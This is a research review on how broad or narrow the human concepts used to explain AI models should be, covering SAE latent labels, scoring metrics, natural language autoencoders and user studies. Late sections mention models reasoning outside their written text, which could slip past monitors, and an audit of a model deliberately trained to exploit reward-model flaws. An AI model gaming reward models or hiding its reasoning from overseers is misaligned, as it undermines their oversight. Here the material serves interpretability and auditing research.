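I(X;C) is the number of bits an item's category gives about which item it is. For N items in categories of size n_c, it equals log₂N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂n_c. D is the average squared distance from an item's vector to the centre of its category. The weight β sets how much D matters, and a lower L is better.

The eight animals used earlier to explain category utility (two each of robins, crows, trout and bass) show how this works. Each animal's eight yes-or-no attributes can serve as its vector. Hearing "animal" leaves all eight possible, hearing "bird" leaves four, and hearing "robin" leaves two.

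| Categories | I(X;C) in bits | D | L when β = 1 | L when β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| "Bird", "fish" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The four species | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The middle level, "bird" and "fish", is best at β = 1, as it was for category utility, but the species are best at β = 3. The middle level is best only if β is between 0.8 and 2, so whoever sets β also influences which level is best. Doubling the length of the vectors has the same effect as multiplying β by four.

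Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and found that the models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters they tried. They conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people tolerate less efficient categories to keep nuance and flexibility. This may be true, but the comparison greatly favours the models. It measures D in the model's own vectors, even for the human categories, and k-means works by making D small, so its clusters will nearly always be more compact than categories made by people who never saw the vectors. A fairer test would also score both sets of categories using distances based on people's similarity judgements.

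### The fox, the cat and the starfish

Research on vision models has compared broad and narrow distinctions more directly. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a task in which people and models see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish. Most of the vision models picked the cat, because they relied more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

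Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected such judgements from 473 people. In some sets, the three pictures came from different categories, which calls for a coarse judgement. In others, all three came from the same category, which calls for a fine one. In the rest, only two shared a category. The table shows how often vision models chose the same picture as most people did, before and after the retraining described below. Guessing would match people's choice 33% of the time.

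| Pictures | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories (coarse) | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category (fine) | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two categories (boundary) | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Like the language models, the vision models agreed with people best on category boundaries. Some had an advantage because they had been trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and the pictures used here came from ImageNet. One of these models, ViT-B, scored only 36.1% on the coarse judgements. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. A classifier can therefore be good at naming lizards without grouping them with other animals.

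Models trained on Ecoset, the collection Sawyer and colleagues used, provide more evidence that a model can learn to recognise named categories without learning how people relate them to one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that these models had severe difficulty matching people's similarity judgements, even though Ecoset's categories are common and concrete.

The researchers retrained models to supply those relations. They started with an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about 1,854 pictures. That is too few pictures to retrain a large vision model safely, so they first fitted a small adjustment to one strong model. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the 66.7% maximum set by people's own inconsistency. The adjusted model then judged ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, and the researchers trained other models to reproduce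 its judgements, including its uncertainty.

Retraining improved the models' coarse judgements most. It moved their representations of pictures from the same basic category closer together and those from different superordinate categories further apart, and it grouped the lizards with the other animals. The retrained models also became less certain about the choices that people took longer to make.

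On coarse judgements, these models matched the majority answer more often than people agreed with each other. Five people judged each set, and taking the majority removes some of their individual quirks, which a model trained on pooled answers is less likely to reproduce. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the models grasp human categories better than people do. Fine judgements improved less, and the best score was no higher than before. The method may therefore help explanations that use a broad concept such as "animal" more than those that distinguish two sparrows.

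Retraining is useful to an overseer because it changes the model to fit her words, so that "animal" describes its internal groups more accurately. It doesn't seem to hurt performance much, since the retrained models did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from a single example each. But only someone who can alter the model can do this. An auditor assessing a bank's existing model can't retrain it and report on the result as if it were the original.

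### Latents and the attributes of birds

An auditor could instead use an SAE to look for human concepts in the model as it is. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested how well latents match human-annotated attributes. They trained four SAE designs on the outputs of two vision models, with dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096. They used the CUB attributes for birds and, for everyday scenes, the objects listed for each picture in the COCO collection.

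A latent matches "striped belly" well if it is active on most pictures with striped bellies and few others. The researchers score this with F₁ = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of latent-activating pictures that have the attribute, and R is the share of pictures with the attribute that activate the latent. They subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance.

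Feature splitting can spread one attribute over several latents, so the method also allows groups of up to three latents, and a group counts as active if any of its latents is active. To build a group, the method picks the best latent, sets aside the pictures it covers, and looks for another latent to cover the rest. It stops when a new latent no longer improves the score. Groups consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did.

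This rule can build a broad attribute out of narrow latents, such as "striped belly" out of latents for fine and bold belly stripes. It can't build "striped belly" out of one latent that responds to stripes and another that responds to bellies, because the pair will also be active on a striped wing or a plain belly. The method therefore works better with latents that are finer than the human attribute than with coarser ones.

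A good match can still be a coincidence, much as a bottleneck model can use a bird's head as a proxy for its tail. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image-editing model change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, with the bird, pose and background kept the same. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. After this edit, the latents matched to "spotted breast" should switch on, and those matched to "plain breast" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, but got nearly the same scores as trained ones on one widely used measure of interpretability.

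Bigger dictionaries did not reliably do better. On CLIP, one of the two vision models, two designs matched the bird attributes best with 256 and 512 latents. A third kept matching them better up to 2,048, but its response to the edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. A designer who looked only at the matches would have chosen a dictionary whose latents often failed to respond when the attribute changed. For the everyday scenes, responses to the edits declined beyond about 1,024 latents in two designs and beyond 2,048 in a third. The fourth, a Matryoshka SAE, kept improving up to 2,048 but scored lower overall.

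Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is sensible for someone who wants latents that correspond to these annotations. But they acknowledge that the quality and granularity of the annotations limit the result. A latent for the fluffy plumage of young birds would get no credit if nobody had annotated plumage by age. With ten times as many attributes, a larger dictionary might have scored best. "Moderate" can also mean different things for different models, since all of these dictionaries were small compared with the roughly 100,000-latent dictionaries that other researchers have trained on language models.

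None of the SAEs matched the bird attributes nearly as well as classifiers trained to detect them from the same vectors. The vision model encoded more of what people notice about birds than the latents isolated. An auditor who finds no latent for "spotted breast" therefore shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't encode spots.

### From shared names to shared predictions

Vision-language models learn from text in which people call sparrows "birds", so they are likely to use that word however they group things internally. Even people don't always reason at the level they name. The young people from Michigan said "bird" but generalised at the level of "sparrow". A model that says "bird" could likewise apply what it learned about sparrows to all birds, only to other sparrows, or to anything small and brown.

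If a model's internal representations matched people's more closely, human-like reasoning would be more likely but not guaranteed. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) review research across psychology, neuroscience and machine learning in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, and warn that a closer match does not always lead to more human-like behaviour.

How well models match human concepts also depends on which humans are studied. The Italian speakers were 18 to 35 years old. The people who judged the odd one out were 18 to 50, spoke fluent English and signed up through a research website. The typicality ratings are about fifty years old, and a single crowd worker annotated each CUB picture. Retraining a model on pooled answers moves it towards the average answer. If that average separates bats from birds, the retrained model may suit a volunteer in Michigan better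 but an Itza' volunteer worse. It could also suit a bird expert worse if most respondents couldn't tell one sparrow from another.

Researchers could test whether a model reasons with human concepts by using the method that anthropologists used with the Itza' and the students, which measures how far a new fact generalizes. They could retrain the survey model to reject a few pictures of house sparrows, then see whether it also rejects other sparrows, pigeons, or brown gloves on fences. People from several communities would see the same few pictures and predict what else the model will now reject. If their predictions were right, the model's concept would cover much the same things as theirs, regardless of the labels used. If the model started rejecting gloves, someone relying on the label "bird" or "house sparrow" would not have predicted it.

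The same test could work for concepts that have no pictures. Researchers could train a loan model to accept applicants whose pay stops every summer, then ask the clerk and the farmer which other gaps in income the model will now accept.

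## What is lost when a label is too broad or too narrow

A familiar word can misdescribe part of a model even when everyone agrees on its meaning. Suppose the clerk and the farmer agree on what "unstable income" covers, but the unit with that label responds only to applicants who have just changed jobs. The label is too broad, so both will expect the model to respond to gaps in pay that don't affect it. Researchers look for such mistakes by comparing the cases a label covers with the cases that activate the unit. Several common ways of making this comparison miss almost all mistakes of one kind.

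### Four labels for one unit

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that activates only on pets. There are six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the first three activate the unit. The paper treats a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active and scores it in three ways:

- **Recall** is the share of the pictures activating the unit that the label covers.
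- **Precision** is the share of the pictures the label covers that activate the unit.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** counts the pictures that the label covers and that also activate the unit, then divides by the number that do at least one of the two.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

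Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU gives "pet" the best score by itself. (Klotz and colleagues, who matched latents to bird attributes, used the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treated the latent as the predictor.)

The example has an exact label because English has the word "pet". If the only candidates were "dog" and "animal", "dog" would score higher, at 0.67 to 0.5. But without the pictures of the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would score 0.75 and beat "dog", even though the unit and the candidate words were the same. When no familiar word fits exactly, the choice of test pictures can determine whether the label is too broad or too narrow.

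IoU also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A label that covers half the right pictures and no others scores 0.5, and so does one that covers all the right pictures and an equal number of wrong ones. These mistakes could have very different consequences for an overseer who watches the unit or switches it off to change what the model does.

| Label on the pet unit | If she watches it | If she switches it off |
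|---|---|---|
| "Dog" (too narrow) | She takes activity as a sign of a dog when the picture may show a cat | She may also change how the model handles cats |
| "Animal" (too broad) | She takes inactivity as a sign that there is no animal when there may be a bear | She may leave the model's handling of bears as it was |

For a safety auditor, a broad label is probably more dangerous, because she would think she had dealt with something she had missed. A narrow label is worse for someone making a small correction to a working system, because if the label leaves out cats, she has no reason to check them. A label can also be both too broad and too narrow. If the concept is pets, "furry animal" would wrongly include a bear and leave out a goldfish.

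### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of the scoring methods. Both start with the correct label for a unit and a list of the inputs that label covers. In the missing-labels test, they remove each input with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add randomly chosen inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. With the six animals, the extra-labels test turns "pet" into "animal", because doubling the list adds all three remaining pictures.

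A sound method should give the altered list a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues counted only drops of more than 0.001 and passed a method if the score dropped for over 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real units.

| Scoring method | Score dropped with missing labels | Score dropped with extra labels |
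|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Of the 18 methods, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F₁ and AUPRC (the area under a curve that plots precision against recall).

Most of the failures happen because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 pictures out of 100,000. If a label covers those 10 and 10 others, its accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.99%, but its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters for SAEs because training encourages their latents to be inactive on most inputs.

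These tests set a low bar, because a drop of 0.001 is tiny. Random additions also imitate a broad label only crudely, because "animal" adds bears and monkeys to the pets, not random objects. However, Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results with real broader categories.

They also checked how well each method picked out the correct label for units whose function they already knew, such as a classifier's output for one category. Correlation had the highest average score, 0.88 out of 1, followed by IoU and F₁ at 0.81, precision at 0.80 and recall at 0.67. Precision may have scored this well, despite failing the missing-labels test, because few of the wrong candidates were narrower versions of the right label, so its main weakness seldom mattered.

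### Why the strongest examples favour broad labels

Researchers very often check a label by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the label describes them. For the pet unit, people would see two dogs and a cat, and "animal" describes all three. They would not see the bear, the picture that shows the label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this procedure measures only recall.

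Some researchers add randomly chosen inputs to the strongest ones, but this doesn't help much. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, adding extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of units. Random inputs seldom include a near miss. If a label wrongly covers one text in a thousand, a sample of 25 random texts has only about a 2.5% chance of including one of those errors.

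Other researchers start from the label, generate new inputs that fit it and see whether the unit activates. This method has the opposite bias. If the label is "dog", every generated dog activates the pet unit and the label looks perfect, because the test includes no cats. An evaluator limited to small tests would do better to combine the two procedures than to run more of either.

### New text and near misses

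A label can also look too broad because the latent activates unreliably. If a latent's examples are all harmful requests, an auditor might assume that it activates on every harmful request, but the examples don't include any that it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the chance that it activates on texts similar to its examples. To measure it, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, had the model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent.

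Tian and colleagues did not show the language model any label. When they tried adding automatic descriptions of the latents, the new texts became less likely to activate those latents. After reading samples, they think this happened because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

The researchers applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2-2B. Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The share is small, but an auditor can't identify these latents from the usual score. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they compared. They had to leave out nearly 80% of the million-latent SAE's latents because they were too rarely active or no longer responded to shortened versions of their examples, so the results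 may describe the simpler latents best.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" and "small" because narrower latents activate on those words instead. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except 'short' and 'small'", but for some latents the list of exceptions might be too long to read.

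The other option is to change the latent so that the short label becomes true. Jin and colleagues add a penalty to SAE training. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activity over many inputs, then add up the results across latents. If one latent covers four inputs with a strength of 1 each, the penalty is √4, or 2. If two latents cover two inputs each, it is √2 + √2, or about 2.83, so the penalty favors keeping the concept in one latent. It applies mainly to latents with similar decoder directions, because otherwise it would push unrelated concepts together. In their tests, it reduced both splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse.

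Testing a label on near misses can show whether it is too narrow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a labelling agent called DAFI that does this. A language model writes some texts that fit the proposed label and others that fall just outside it. Let A be the share of fitting texts that activate the latent, and B the share of near misses that don't. The label's score is their harmonic mean:

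S = 2AB / (A + B)

If half the texts for "animal" are about wild animals, which don't activate the pet unit, A is 0.5. The near misses might be plants and robots, which don't activate it either, so B is 1 and the score is 0.67. For "dog", A is 1. If half the near misses are cats and half are wolves, B is 0.5 and the score is again 0.67. But if the language model produces only wolves and foxes as near misses, "dog" scores 1. The test can reveal that a label is too narrow only if a person or model supplies a near miss that activates the unit, such as a cat.

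On 100 latents, DAFI's labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent, SAGE. DAFI had up to ten rounds to revise each label using feedback from this kind of test, so the comparison probably favours it a little. The result still suggests that many automatic labels have the wrong boundaries and that a program can correct some of them.

### What a latent responds to and what it does

The overseer who switched off the pet unit assumed that it affects how the model handles pets. That may be wrong even if "pet" perfectly describes what activates it. Liu and colleagues describe a latent that responds to words about cats but, when its activation is increased, makes the model more likely to write words such as "cute" and "lovely". "Cat" would be a good label for monitoring this latent but a poor one for adjusting it. Among the latents for which DAFI produced reliable descriptions of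 both what activates them and how they affect the output, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for the same gap by comparing whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on three language models. An SAE scored high on interpretability if automatic labels for its latents could be used to predict correctly which new texts would activate them. It scored high on steering if turning up a latent brought the intended concept into the model's answers while the answers stayed fluent and followed the instructions.

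The rankings of the SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness for steering agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence about its next word, the correlation disappeared.

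Part of the weakness may come from the interpretability score, which is accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Accuracy was one of the methods that failed both label tests, though it works better when the test includes similar numbers of active and inactive texts. The study also compared average scores for SAEs, so it can't show whether a better label would make a particular latent more useful. All the dictionaries were the same size, so the results don't favour broad or narrow latents. An overseer who wants to correct a model, not only predict it, still has to test the latent's effect separately.

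### Language models as raters

People did little of the rating in these studies. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge both interpretability and steering. Tian and colleagues had people check their method, but on only 102 texts. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent, people judged 79% indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. This is good evidence that the failures came from the latents and not the generated texts.

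Liu and colleagues asked two researchers to review 40 latents. The researchers' pass-or-fail verdicts matched the language model's 95% and 92.5% of the time. However, both were experienced with SAEs, and they rated DAFI's account of how a latent's inputs relate to its effects, not whether the label was too broad or too narrow.

These checks measure how closely a language model agrees with a few people, so they don't measure how much overseers differ from one another. If the survey model had a latent for perching birds, "passerine" would probably score very well because a language model can identify passerines, but many volunteers could not use the label to predict anything. A language model would also be unlikely to count bats as birds, as an Itza' reader might. To measure these differences, researchers would have to give the same labels to volunteers, bird experts and people from other communities,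 and score each group's predictions separately. A designer could then use each group's scores to choose between "passerine" and a list of familiar birds.

### Translating activity into free text

A short label can describe a concept at only one level of detail, but a paragraph can include several. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed a tool that writes such paragraphs about a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the tool as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text, and says that people have to interpret the output of earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

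The company has a practical reason to want text that people can read directly. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), its interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models down into components, but now does more work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. One worry is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers who read only the written reasoning could miss problems. Lindsey argues that this makes monitoring internal activity more urgent.

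*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as two language models that start as copies of the one under study. One turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the other turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards both for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The tool resembles an SAE, except that a text replaces the list of active latents. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

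The output for one token is usually four or five short passages, totaling up to about 500 tokens. For example, while the model was reading a history of Korea, one passage described the content as historical records of the Joseon dynasty, and another mentioned a historical figure named Jungjong. When a language model compared claims like these with the original texts, broad claims about themes were correct more often than specific claims about names, quotations and other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the output for its themes, and to trust a specific claim more if it appears at several tokens.

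To be safer, an overseer has to rely on broader claims. These are enough for an auditor looking for ideas to investigate, but a loan applicant needs specific reasons, which a tool like this is more likely to get wrong. She could waste her appeal disproving a reason that played no part in the model's decision.

Researchers can't check these texts in the way they check a label. A label applies to many inputs, so it has a boundary to test, whereas each of these texts describes one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several indirect checks instead:

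- They tested whether the texts recovered facts that should be present in the activations, and found that the texts improved during training.
- They deleted one claim at a time and rebuilt the activation. Removing true claims did more harm on average, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims.
- They edited a text about a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and used the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to alter the model's activations. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time.
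- They compared the texts with active SAE latents and generally found strong agreement, though the texts often made more specific claims than the latents could confirm.

The counted false claims were about the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check, because nobody has a record of its beliefs or intentions to compare them with.

The training doesn't directly set how broad or narrow the descriptions should be. It favours details that help to rebuild the activation, and the length limit restricts how many can be included. But the researchers also influenced the breadth of the descriptions before this training began, when they had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts to give the two models a starting point. They asked Claude for four or five features of about 5 to 15 words each, with the instruction to "be specific and precise". The format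 of those summaries persisted through the later training. A prompt for one broad theme might well have led to broader descriptions, much as a smaller dictionary gives an SAE broader latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Asking for precision may also have encouraged some of the invented details.

One of their experiments shows how broad and narrow descriptions can help with different parts of an audit. In an earlier study, a team that included some of the researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. In the new experiment, an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with that model and why.

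With the SAE, the agent found narrow latents, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea that connected the model's odd habits. With the free-text tool, the agent could find that idea even without access to the model's training data, but it did not find significantly more of the individual habits. The SAE might have done better if its training texts had mentioned the supposed flaws, as in earlier research. Because the agent was a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), the experiment can't show whether a person would have made the same connection from the same text.

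## Whether granularity changes how well people use explanations

Studies that give explanations to people measure different outcomes, such as preference, prediction and error detection, and an explanation can do well on one but poorly on another. A survey volunteer might like the explanation "bird" because it is quick to read, but her preference doesn't show whether "bird" helps her predict which pictures the model will keep next or detect an error, such as a picture of a glove that the model kept by mistake. Prediction and error detection matter more for an overseer, although people may ignore an explanation they dislike.

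*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of user studies written in 2022, describes an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues on predicting how long people spend reading magazine articles. Non-experts preferred visual explanations but did significantly worse with them.

### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise designers to show no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. Their explanation of a bedroom photograph listed 37. They recruited 125 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person looked at photographs of places such as shops and hotels and tried to work out which of four answers a scene-recognition model had given.

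Three groups had explanations made of weighted concepts: 8 for one group, 16 for another and 32 for the third. They marked which concepts they could see in the photograph, and the screen turned their marks into a score for each of the four answers. A fourth group had ten example pictures for each answer instead of concepts.

| Explanation | People | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
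|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is recall, the share of the concepts in a picture that people marked as present. Recall fell as the lists grew. People also seem to have hurried with longer lists, since the time per concept dropped from about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 with 32. The longest version was so tiring that the researchers gave each person in that group 5 pictures instead of 10.

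Yet prediction accuracy differed by only 1.2 percentage points between the 8-concept and 32-concept groups. Perhaps the concepts people missed often had small weights, as the flower did in the bedroom explanation. The groups were also too small to rule out a real effect. If the standard deviations in the paper describe differences between people, the true accuracy with 32 concepts could be anywhere from about 12 points lower to 10 points higher than with 8. The advantage of 8 concepts over example pictures is just as uncertain.

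The prediction figures for the concept groups aren't based on the answers participants chose, either. The researchers calculated accuracy from participants' marks, using whichever answer those marks gave the highest score. This tests whether people can recognise a lamp or a sofa, but not whether they can reason from the explanation, because the computer worked out the answer from the marks.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the explanation led to the model's actual answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly was certain to be right. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of length, but it removes the main advantage of longer explanations, which can account for more of a model's answers. It also gave participants no chance to notice an explanation that didn't fit the model.

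The number 32 comes mainly from a separate question about preference. Participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model, then chose the one they liked best. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. The other task showed no threshold at 32, which was the longest list anyone saw, and recall fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. The researchers expect that developers looking for faults might accept a longer list if it were more correct.

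So the limit rests on recall and preference, and it concerns only the number of concepts, not their level.

### How a later paper uses the limit

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, cite these results to support their own short explanations. Their method looks for the smallest set of concepts that preserves a model's answer when they erase all other concepts from its activations, and for the smallest set whose removal changes the answer.

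They correctly describe the limit of 32 as a matter of preference. But they add that people were most accurate with 8 concepts, and that earlier work found 8 or fewer "optimal for human accuracy". The earlier study doesn't support so strong a claim, because 8 concepts led by only 1.2 points in small groups, and the study didn't measure accuracy with fewer than 8.

Canizales and colleagues' own results provide a better argument for short explanations. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more pictures than larger sets did, so an analyst could cover most of a model's behaviour with a handful of them. However, two of the most widely applicable explanations for satellite pictures of farmland were "fairy" and "coal". Both are short, but "fairy" would not help anyone predict which fields the model will recognise. A language model judged which concepts were relevant, and no people used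 the explanations.

### The case for moderate detail

Ma concludes from several experiments that explanations of moderate granularity could help people understand an AI system. Because the experiments varied different things, this conclusion is not clear evidence for the basic level.

Mishra and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of granularity level. In their crowdsourced experiments, a balance between coarse and fine explanations helped people estimate what a model would predict. That is the right outcome to measure for an auditor, but they defined granularity by the features in the data, which may not correspond to the levels of a taxonomy.

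The other studies are less directly relevant. Abdul and colleagues related the visual complexity of an explanation to the mental effort of reading it, and proposed a way to trade effort against accuracy. Springer and colleagues found that people benefited from simplified feedback at first and more detail later. Nourani and colleagues' results suggested giving people a higher-level explanation before detailed explanations of single cases. The last two results are about the order in which people see explanations. They fit the proposal to start with "bird" and let the reader ask for more, but they don't show that "bird" is the best level of detail to stop at.

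Which level of granularity counts as "moderate" also depends on the alternatives. If people had to choose between "thing", "bird" and a page of feather measurements, they would probably pick "bird", but that result would not help a designer decide between "bird" and "sparrow".

### Generalisation or mistake

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, varied abstraction more directly. She asked 33 people to rate an AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The system was simulated, which let her control what it appeared to get right and wrong. It explained each decision with five picture snippets that supposedly showed what it had recognised.

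Müller treated a person's position relative to the tracks as the important feature and the person's action as less important. The table's example is a photograph of someone walking on the tracks. The ratings, from 0 to 100, are averages over all the scenes.

| What the snippets had in common with the photograph | Example of the snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Position and action | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
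| Position, with varied actions | People walking or standing on tracks | 54.8 |
| Position, with one wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Action, with varied positions | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

People rated the varied actions no higher than a consistent mistake about the action, and lower than an exact match. She had expected people to value the variety, because it suggests that the system has learned what makes the scene dangerous. A system that responds to anyone on the tracks, whatever they are doing, is more useful than one that responds only to walkers.

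The labels people wrote for the snippets help explain this. They mentioned the position in about 95% of their labels for both the varied actions and the wrong action, but an action in only 37% and 35%, respectively. Many people must have described both sets as something like "person on tracks". Both sets show the same concept at that level, so it is reasonable to rate them alike. It is less clear why the exact match scored higher. The instruction video had mentioned how well the snippets matched the photograph as one thing to consider, which may have encouraged people to mark down any difference.

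A wildlife survey could have the same problem if it explained "bird" with pictures. A volunteer who sees a duck, an owl and a crow next to her photograph of a sparrow might think that the model confuses species, when the pictures are meant to show that it responds to birds in general. The word "bird" would make this clearer. Müller cites earlier research in which people categorised objects more narrowly from pictures than from names, so the form of an explanation may affect how broad it seems.

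These ratings can't show whether snippets help people detect errors, because participants decided whether the system was right before they saw any snippets. They rated how well it had done its job afterward. When they thought it had wrongly called a scene safe, only the ratings for surface-feature snippets differed reliably from the rest.

### What users of a bird app wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and some at each level knew a lot about AI, so the study is useful for separating knowledge of birds from knowledge of AI.

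Beginners asked for both broader and more specific answers from the app. One wanted a broader answer when the app was unsure, such as that the bird was in the wren family. Two people who said they knew nothing about birds wanted the app to identify the type of sound in a recording, since one species can have several songs as well as alarm calls and calls that only young birds make. A more experienced user asked for the same thing. These users wanted the detail so that they could check the answer, which was hard to do without it.

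One way to act on the request for "wren" is to choose the level by the model's confidence. Suppose the model gives a 45% probability to a house wren, 40% to a Carolina wren and 15% to a sparrow. "House wren" is more likely to be wrong than right, but "wren" has an 85% chance of being right. A program could move up the taxonomy until the probability passes some threshold. This only works if the model's probabilities are reliable. The explanation would also have to match the level of the answer, because evidence that fits all wrens can't justify "house wren".

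The right level of granularity also depends on how people plan to use explanations. Of the 20 users, 14 hoped to learn to identify birds better by themselves, and a label chosen for a beginner will stop suiting her if she learns from it. Seven talked about deciding when to believe the app. An experienced birder said he would be more sceptical if the explanation mentioned a long beak and the bird didn't have one. Catching errors this way requires a concept specific enough to check against the picture.

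The explanations in *Help Me Help the AI* were mock-ups, and the interviews recorded needs, intentions and opinions. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people prefer concepts to heat maps and example pictures because concepts resemble human reasoning. In their own experiment, however, concepts had little or no advantage over example pictures when people had to predict the model's answer.

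### Experts reading a model's latents

People who inspect a model through an SAE have to work with its latents, however fine or coarse they are. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEfarer, a tool for this kind of inspection, and tried it with five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability. The model under study classified news articles as world, sport, business, or science and technology. Its SAE had 6,144 latents, 8 of which were active on each token.

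Nobody could read thousands of latents in half an hour, so the tool ranks them by their connection to the model's answers. For example, a user can ask for latents that are active when the model misclassifies science articles as business. The tool shows short extracts that activate each latent, and the user works out what the latent means. The latents in the paper represent concepts ranging from hostages to the Nintendo Wii and DS games consoles.

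The choice of extracts can affect how specific a latent appears. One latent was most active on text about nuclear weapons and less active on text about international conflict in general. The tool shows the strongest examples by default, so a student would probably label the latent "nuclear weapons" and then wonder why it was active on a story about troops. A broader label would cover more of the latent's activity but describe its strongest activity less precisely.

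The students had half an hour to explore the model. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100 and generally liked the rankings. However, some latents had no clear meaning, or didn't respond as expected when a student typed in new text. Most students wanted to see all the latents active on one article, which suggests that looking at single latents was too narrow for some of their questions.

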